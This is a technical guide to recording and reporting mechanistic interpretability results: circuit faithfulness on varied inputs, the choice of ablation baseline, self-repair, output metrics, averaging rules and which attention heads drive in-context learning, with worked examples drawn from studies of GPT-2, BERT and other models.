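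Many of the IOI prompts on which the circuit fails worst involve a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, though they did not locate any. Their dataset had only eight objects, so other words could cause failures that nobody has looked for. Seven of the ten worst unmatched docstring pairs use the same contrast prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit outputs "file" even though the test prompt does not contain that word.

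The greater-than circuit held up best. Its worst unmatched cases pair a late starting year, such as 1694, with a contrast year ending in 01. Few years in the century remain after the starting year, but almost all remain after the contrast year, so a large divergence is predictable. Even in these cases, the circuit and the model agreed on the most likely answer. In the worst matched case, the divergence is 8.47 standard deviations above the mean but only 0.60 in absolute terms, so a record should give both figures.

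The worst case also depends on how many prompts the researcher drew. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore prove a rule for estimating a high percentile instead:

1. Draw *n* independent prompts and sort their divergences from smallest to largest.
2. To bound the *p*-th percentile (with *p* written as a fraction), choose a small safety margin *ε* and take the value at rank (*p* + *ε*)*n*, rounded up.
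3. This value is too low only if at least that many draws fell below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability *p*, so the binomial distribution gives the exact risk.

A bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 95% probability requires 1,049 prompts at a margin of half a percentage point. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability and a margin of 0.05 points, it requires 31,236. With 200 prompts, the size of Nainani and colleagues' datasets, even the largest observed value has only an 87% chance of reaching the true 99th percentile (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The draws must also be independent, so the million pairs formed from 1,000 test and 1,000 contrast prompts should count as only 1,000.

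*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for proof instead of sampling. It defines an input-robust circuit as one that matches the model's output to within a stated tolerance for every input within a set distance of the chosen examples. The definition also fixes the replacement values. The distance is numerical, so the guarantee does not cover a reworded sentence beyond that distance.

### A BERT neuron with several apparent meanings

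Some claims about a part of a model change when researchers test the same part on text from a different source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether single neurons in the language model BERT stand for concepts. They used the common method of finding the sentences that activate a neuron most and looking for something those sentences share.

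The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer differed between datasets. On 164,246 questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of a song, so the obvious claim was that the neuron detects questions about songs. On Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

The test used four collections of text, with 624,712 sentences in all. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so finding a pattern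 is weak evidence that a neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, similar sentences lie close together within a region, and people tend to see patterns. Their revised claim is that a direction can track a concept within one collection without tracking it elsewhere. Some directions do track a concept more widely. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across a neuron's activation range for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

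They recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a related check, counting how many sub-collections of a large, varied corpus a neuron's top prompts come from. If they all come from one sub-collection, the apparent concept may be specific to that source.

### Negative name movers on general text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the scores of names, help the model avoid overconfident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They found that the head acts against repetition in general:

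1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, and the head lowers that name's score. The original label mentions names because the words the model was about to repeat in those prompts were names.

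McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head influenced most, and 80% of the sample fitted the three steps. They then altered the head so that it could only suppress copies. The altered head kept 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions across OpenWebText. The revised claim is that copy suppression is the main role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This claim leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained and does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

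The wider description also helps explain why the IOI circuit still works after its name mover heads are removed. Without them, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This accounts for 39% of the compensation for the lost heads.

Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of the head's wider role. On sequences of random tokens repeated twice, the negative name movers also lowered the score of the correct next token. Such sequences are easy to add to a set of test inputs, and a component that behaves the same way on them is probably not specific to the task under study.

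### Entity binding in longer lists

A language model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?" This requires entity binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second group and returns the person from that group. The best evidence came from prompts with two or three groups. Studies with seven groups also found the positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

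Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used between 3 and 20 groups. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ran two of those on all ten of their tasks. They also designed contrast prompts that would distinguish the positional mechanism from two alternatives, as in this pair:

| | Test prompt | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
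| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copy the activation at the last token from the contrast prompt into the test prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. What the model then says depends on what the activation carries:

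- "Jam" means it carries a position, the second group.
- "Ale" means it carries the word in the question, "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means it carries a pointer to the answer word itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means the patch had no effect.

With 20 groups, position controlled the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for the rest. Models need the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the position of "Tim" cannot hold information about the "tea" that follows it.

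The revised claim is that models combine all three mechanisms, in proportions that depend on where the group is in the list and where the answer is in the group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula and scored how closely its predictions matched a Gemma model's, with 1 as a perfect match. The formula averaged 0.95. Using position alone averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. The positional claim still holds for short lists, so the record of that claim needs an entry for the number of groups.

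The revised claim also depends on input length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, and at first the pattern barely changed. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Scores for each type of input

Using more varied inputs isn't enough if the study reports only one score for all of them. Rai and colleagues showed this by finding circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and for an equal mixture of the two. On their faithfulness scale, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

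| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit does well on both tasks, mostly because it contains parts of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. A high score on a mixed dataset therefore does not show that the model uses a single mechanism.

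Even within one task, a circuit found on one kind of prompt may not work on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or passive sentences instead of active ones, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI the figures were 3, 14 and 4, while for completing a repeated sequence, the circuits in all nine pairs transferred in both directions. In one Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

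A circuit may also fail on a new type of input because the model fails there too. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in digits with sums written in words. When a model did not use its digit circuit on a sum written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong, though using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer. A record should therefore give the model's score next to the circuit's for every input type, as Nainani and colleagues did.

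*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports its inputs in a way that others can use. The paper tests a circuit for subject-verb agreement on subjects and verbs that were not used to find it, and on six altered versions of the main template. The circuit scored 83% on the original template and 81% to 88% on most of the altered ones. The paper also reports the exception, a sentence with an adverb just before the verb that the model has to predict, so readers know to test the circuit again before reusing it on such sentences.

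## Recording what replaced the removed activations

An ablation removes only the difference between a component's real activation and the value that replaces it, called the ablation baseline. Two studies that use the same prompts but different baselines can therefore test different claims.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation into two terms. One is its average μ over a set of reference texts, and the other is the variation δ(*x*) specific to the input *x*. The common baselines treat these terms differently:

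- Zero ablation replaces μ + δ(*x*) with 0, which removes both terms.
- Mean ablation replaces it with μ, which removes only the variation.
- Resample ablation replaces it with μ + δ(*x*′), the activation from another input *x*′. This removes the original variation and adds that of *x*′.

Mean and resample ablation preserve any information that the reference texts share. In the IOI test, for example, they preserve the cue that a name comes next.

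### What speaks for each baseline

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the ablated part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or may be inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

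Tests of a Pythia-2.8B circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays show a clear case of spoofing. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead replaced its activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the replacements carried a wrong answer. The circuit on its own also scored 0% under this baseline. This score does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they were only trying to locate where recall happens.

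| Baseline | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no reference texts and tests complete removal | Zero is arbitrary and may be far from any normal activation |
| Mean | Stays closer to normal activations and isolates what varies | Depends on which reference texts the researcher averages, and how many |
| Resample | Uses an activation that the model really produces | Can insert a wrong answer, and varies from draw to draw |
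| Noise | Needs no second prompt | Depends on the noise level, and leaves some of the original signal in place |
| Optimal | Does the least damage of any fixed value | Needs training, and depends on the prompts and the loss used for it |

Resampling can use a random prompt or one matched to the test prompt. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the test prompt, so its activations conflict less with the rest of the run. But Li and Janson point out that a matched prompt may also reveal information about the test prompt, and that some tasks have no natural matched prompt.

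Zero ablation has drawbacks but suits some questions. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers therefore used zero ablation and interpreted a large effect "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal".

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. It replaces a part's activation with the constant *a*\* that keeps the model's output as close as possible to normal, on average over the task's prompts:

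*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output with the part set to *a*, normal output)

Here *L* measures the distance between two outputs. No other replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage, because any such replacement is a constant or a random draw from several constants, and the average damage over several constants cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation is spoofing.

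By that measure, most of the damage found with the older baselines comes from spoofing. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. The best IOI circuit with 1,000 connections differed from the full model by 62% less than under mean ablation and by 88% less than under resampling. Li and Janson take this to mean that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than researchers had thought. The trained constants may also account for some of the improvement, since training adjusts them until the circuit succeeds. They can hold anything that is the same for every prompt in the task, such as the fact that a name comes next, so optimal ablation, like mean ablation, does not test whether the circuit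 can compute this.

### Six choices behind one score

The baseline is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to describe an ablation. The table compares the IOI circuit's faithfulness test with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts.

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons | Heads | Layers |
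| Component type | Nodes, edges, branches | Nodes | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean, another run's activation | Mean | Activation from the clean run |
| Token positions | All, or specified ones | Specified | Specified |
| Direction | Destroy the signal, or restore it | Destroy | Restore |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else | The parts under test |

A node is a part's whole output, which every later part can receive. An edge is the connection from one part to another, so ablating it changes only what the second part receives from the first. A branch is a complete path from input to output. Testing branches is the most specific method, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical.

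If the circuit is right, the expected result depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set it is applied to. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring clean activations inside the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring them everywhere else should not. Ablating every edge outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit's nodes, because restored nodes can also send the clean signal through edges outside the circuit.

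Miller and colleagues then re-scored the IOI circuit, changing the choices behind the original 87%:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Resample from three-name prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
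| Ignore the circuit's token positions and ablate at all of them | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions but tested it on nodes. The edge test at the specified positions therefore represents their hypothesis best, and it is the test that gives a median score well over 100%. The ablated edges must, on balance, have been lowering the logit difference. Miller and colleagues suggest that researchers who had seen such scores might have chosen different edges. The order of averaging also changes the score, as explained in the section on metrics.

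Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation to how the circuit is specified, using edge ablation if it is specified by edges and position-specific ablation if it is specified by positions. They think the other choices often have no single correct answer.

### One edge in the X-Proportion model

Disagreements between baselines are hard to settle in a trained model because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used a model built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer.

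The X-Proportion model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w" the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one head in each, but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head:

1. The MLP marks every character that is an "x".
2. The head averages the marks over the current and earlier characters, and this average is the output.

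To do this, the head needs the marks from the MLP. It also needs to identify which characters came earlier, and it gets their positions through an edge directly from the input. The head uses no other information from that edge.

Suppose a researcher takes replacement activations from "z w w y x", for which the right outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5.

| Edge ablated | With zero | With the activation from "z w w y x" |
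|---|---|---|
| MLP to head (marks) | The head loses the marks, and the outputs are wrong | The outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 |
| Input to head (positions) | The head loses the order of the characters, and the outputs are wrong | The outputs stay at 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 |

The third character is in third position in both strings, so resampling gives the head the same position information it already had. The input-to-head edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Both answers are correct, and a researcher can choose between them by deciding whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

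This had already affected a 2023 comparison by Conmy and colleagues of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but Conmy and colleagues graded them against the circuits required under zero ablation, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuits required under resampling. They tested two compiled models, and all three algorithms scored perfectly on both.

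### Noise and token replacement in factual recall

Causal tracing adds random noise to the words that name the subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the clean activations at the subject's last token in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

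The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, in line with the original claim that early to middle MLP layers recall the fact, but that peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

Token replacement and noise also picked out different heads on IOI prompts. Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right name, token replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the duplicate token heads they looked for, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head.

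They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" similarly. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers about half of the lost logit difference under noise and all of it under token replacement.

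Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs of prompts exist. If a study uses noise, its record should state the exact noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly.

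The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. Almost every method found all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the noisy subject with a trained constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, where the effect was small, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise gave the less sharp peak in this comparison, so a sharp peak does not reliably indicate a good or a bad baseline.

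### When later parts make up for the loss

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads in the IOI circuit mask the effect of removing the name movers. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

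This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated each layer's attention and MLP outputs in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, using activations from other prompts, and compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
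- The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and later layers respond.

In most layers the total effect was smaller, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose something they may have relied on. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score, but lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer.

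Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. However, the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and for some tokens the model did better without the head.

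Some of this compensation comes from a step called LayerNorm rather than from backup. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by a factor of 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

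The baseline affects how often ablating a head shrinks the LayerNorm divisor. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank for 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor at its normal value.

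Layers also offset each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction scales with the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, making the ablated layer look less influential than it is. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so experience with GPT-2's IOI circuit may be a poor guide to how much ablations understate a layer's influence in newer models.

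A small ablation effect can mean that a part does nothing, or that it does a lot but something else compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches still work despite this, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few parts matter far more than the rest. But parts near the cut-off may be misclassified.

Gong and colleagues look for the missing backups with a second round of ablations:

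1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure the effect.
2. Ablate the heads already known to do the job, then ablate each candidate again.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In the IOI circuit, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time. The method depends on knowing the main heads in advance. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

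### Fields to record and a second baseline

For an ablation or patching result, the record should state:

- the parts ablated, and whether the study ablated nodes, edges or branches
- the replacement value, in enough detail to reproduce it:
  - for a mean, the reference texts, their number, and whether the average is separate for each template and position
  - for resampling, the pairing rule and the number of draws
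  - for noise, its level and the words it alters
  - for optimal ablation, the training prompts and the loss
- the token positions
- whether the study destroyed the signal or restored it, and whether it did so inside or outside the circuit
- whether LayerNorm's divisor was free to change
- the direct effect, as well as the ablation effect, of any part that the claim dismisses as unimportant
- the main result under a second baseline

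Results often hold when an experiment is repeated with a second baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study how much circuits for different tasks overlap, then repeated their main experiments with mean ablation on five models and six tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 at their main settings, and their conclusions held.

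*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a result that held under resampling but not under zero or mean ablation. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on words about as common as those used to find them, a statistically significant advantage in every model. Under zero ablation, the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model, but this check was weak for the larger models because the shared core used for comparison had almost stopped working. The paper attributes the original advantage to the resampled activations rather than to specialised circuits.

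The risk seems to grow with the share of the model that the researcher ablates. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, tests every circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, some of its circuits for completing Python docstrings fell to zero accuracy, while another kept 92%. The paper therefore states that the number of edges it reports for a circuit does not imply that the circuit works with everything else set to zero.

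The choice of second baseline depends on the first. After resampling, the most useful check is mean ablation over the same contrast prompts. Both remove the same variation, so a large gap between the results suggests that the individual replacements added something. After zero ablation, mean ablation shows whether the part matters for what differs between prompts or only supplies something they all need. If the first baseline was a mean and the claim is that a circuit performs the whole task, zero ablation tests whether the circuit can do so without the information that the averages preserve. Researchers can also vary the other choices, and the section on rival explanations describes a study that ran 15,840 combinations.

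## Recording the metric, the averaging and the uncertainty

After choosing the inputs and the ablation, a researcher has to turn the model's outputs into a number. This takes a metric to score the output on each prompt, a rule for combining the scores, and an estimate of how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment. The metric deserves the most care because it was the largest source of conflicting claims in a study covered in the section on rival explanations.

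### Four metrics for the same output

| Metric | For an IOI prompt | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit for "Mary" minus logit for "John" | Any shift between the two names, even a small one | Changes that affect both names equally |
| Probability | The chance of "Mary" among all tokens | Shifts in the middle of the scale | Parts that work against "Mary" when its probability is already near zero |
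| Accuracy | Whether "Mary" is the top answer | Shifts that change the top answer | Contributions too small to do so alone |
| KL divergence | The gap between the whole output and the normal one | Any change to any token | Whether the change had anything to do with the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference because a part that adds to the residual stream can easily raise a logit by a fixed amount. How much this raises the probability depends on the initial probability. For example, adding 2 to the logit for "Mary" raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%.

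Logit difference can also mislead. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong name the higher logit. A patch that only damages the model lowers that logit and raises the logit difference, so it appears to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' logits separately to see which one changed.

Probability has a different weakness. When it starts near zero, it has little room to fall, so heads that lower it are hard to detect. Zhang and Nanda found this when they looked for the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it. Logit difference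 has no such floor, and they found both heads with that metric. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and they missed both heads using probability.

The metric also affects where a fact seems to be recalled. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall by restoring MLP activations at different tokens of the subject. When they used token replacement, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

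Negative heads can also make circuit scores misleading. A circuit that contains half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's logit difference and look complete. KL divergence helps because it penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as for not being confident enough. However, it also counts differences outside the claim, such as the IOI circuit's output of "them" in an earlier example.

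Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. They think accuracy is better suited to a final check of whether the model gets the answer right than to a search for parts that each contribute a little.

### Averaging before or after dividing

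There are two ways to average faithfulness over prompts. Suppose a study has only two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so faithfulness is 89%. Dividing first and then averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Whether the circuit appears to fall short of the model or overshoot it therefore depends on the order of these steps.

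The ratio of the means weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The mean of the ratios weights them equally, so prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero can strongly affect the average. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. The ratio also stops making sense when the model gives the wrong name a higher logit, because a circuit that gives the right name a higher logit then gets a negative score.

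The IOI circuit's 87% score is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues calculated the mean of the ratios instead, the score was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently better on prompts that name "John" before "Mary" than on prompts that name "Mary" first.

The ratio of means avoids extreme values but lets errors cancel. In the two-prompt example, the circuit's logit difference is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second. The average absolute error is 0.75, a third of the model's average logit difference, but the shortfall in the ratio of means is only 11%. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of scores across IOI prompts and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They advise reporting the worst case along with the average. If a study publishes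 the model's and the circuit's logit differences for every prompt, readers can calculate whichever summary they need.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of any size. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, the head predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry".

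Researchers already measured in-context learning in two ways. Some used few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right after seeing a few worked examples of the task. Others compared the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, early and late in a text. Olsson and colleagues chose the second method as the more general and used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models without MLPs, but described their evidence for large models as correlational.

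Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters:

1. They gave every head an induction score, based on how strongly it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
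2. They gave every head a function-vector score. For this, they shuffled the answers in the worked examples, put back the head's average activation from unshuffled prompts, and measured how far the right answer recovered.
3. They mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads on each score.
4. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt, and the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts.

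Ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters, and their results suggest a reason. Beyond the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount throughout the text, while the increase from ablating induction heads kept growing. The score is early loss minus late loss, so an ablation that adds 0.3 to the loss at both the 50th and 500th tokens leaves it unchanged. In the one conventionally built model, with 9% of heads ablated,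 removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text.

The other two models reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running them more than once. Both relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did, although function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance.

### How much the metric explains

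Yin and Steinhardt call the metric the most significant reason for the earlier conclusion. This explanation fits Olsson and colleagues' work, but it cannot account for a later study that reached a similar conclusion using few-shot accuracy. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to recognise whether four letters repeat a pair, as in "X H X H". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating random heads cut it only to 85.9%.

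Yin and Steinhardt offer a second explanation for such results. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, but the scores are correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads.

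It is less clear that overlap explains the letter task. Crosbie and Shutova also left the induction heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy still fell to 65.3%, so the copying pattern itself seems to matter there. A head with both roles might lose both when its attention is blocked, so overlap could still explain the drop. But Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, so their experiments do not show what happens with letter patterns.

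Their third explanation is model size. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and much of the earlier causal evidence came from small models.

The revised claim is that function-vector heads contribute most to few-shot accuracy on the tasks tested, particularly in larger models. Induction heads can still contribute more to the token-loss difference. A record that describes the behaviour only as "in-context learning" would make these two findings seem contradictory.

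### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Even with the metric and averaging rule settled, a score from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out a procedure for attaching an interval to it. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score *Y* that always lies between 0 and 1. The estimand is the expected score:

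*θ* = average of *Y*(*x*, *i*), with input *x* and intervention *i* drawn from the declared distributions

If the researcher fixes the number of independent runs *n* in advance, the estimate will be within *ε* of *θ* with probability at least 1 − *δ* when

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

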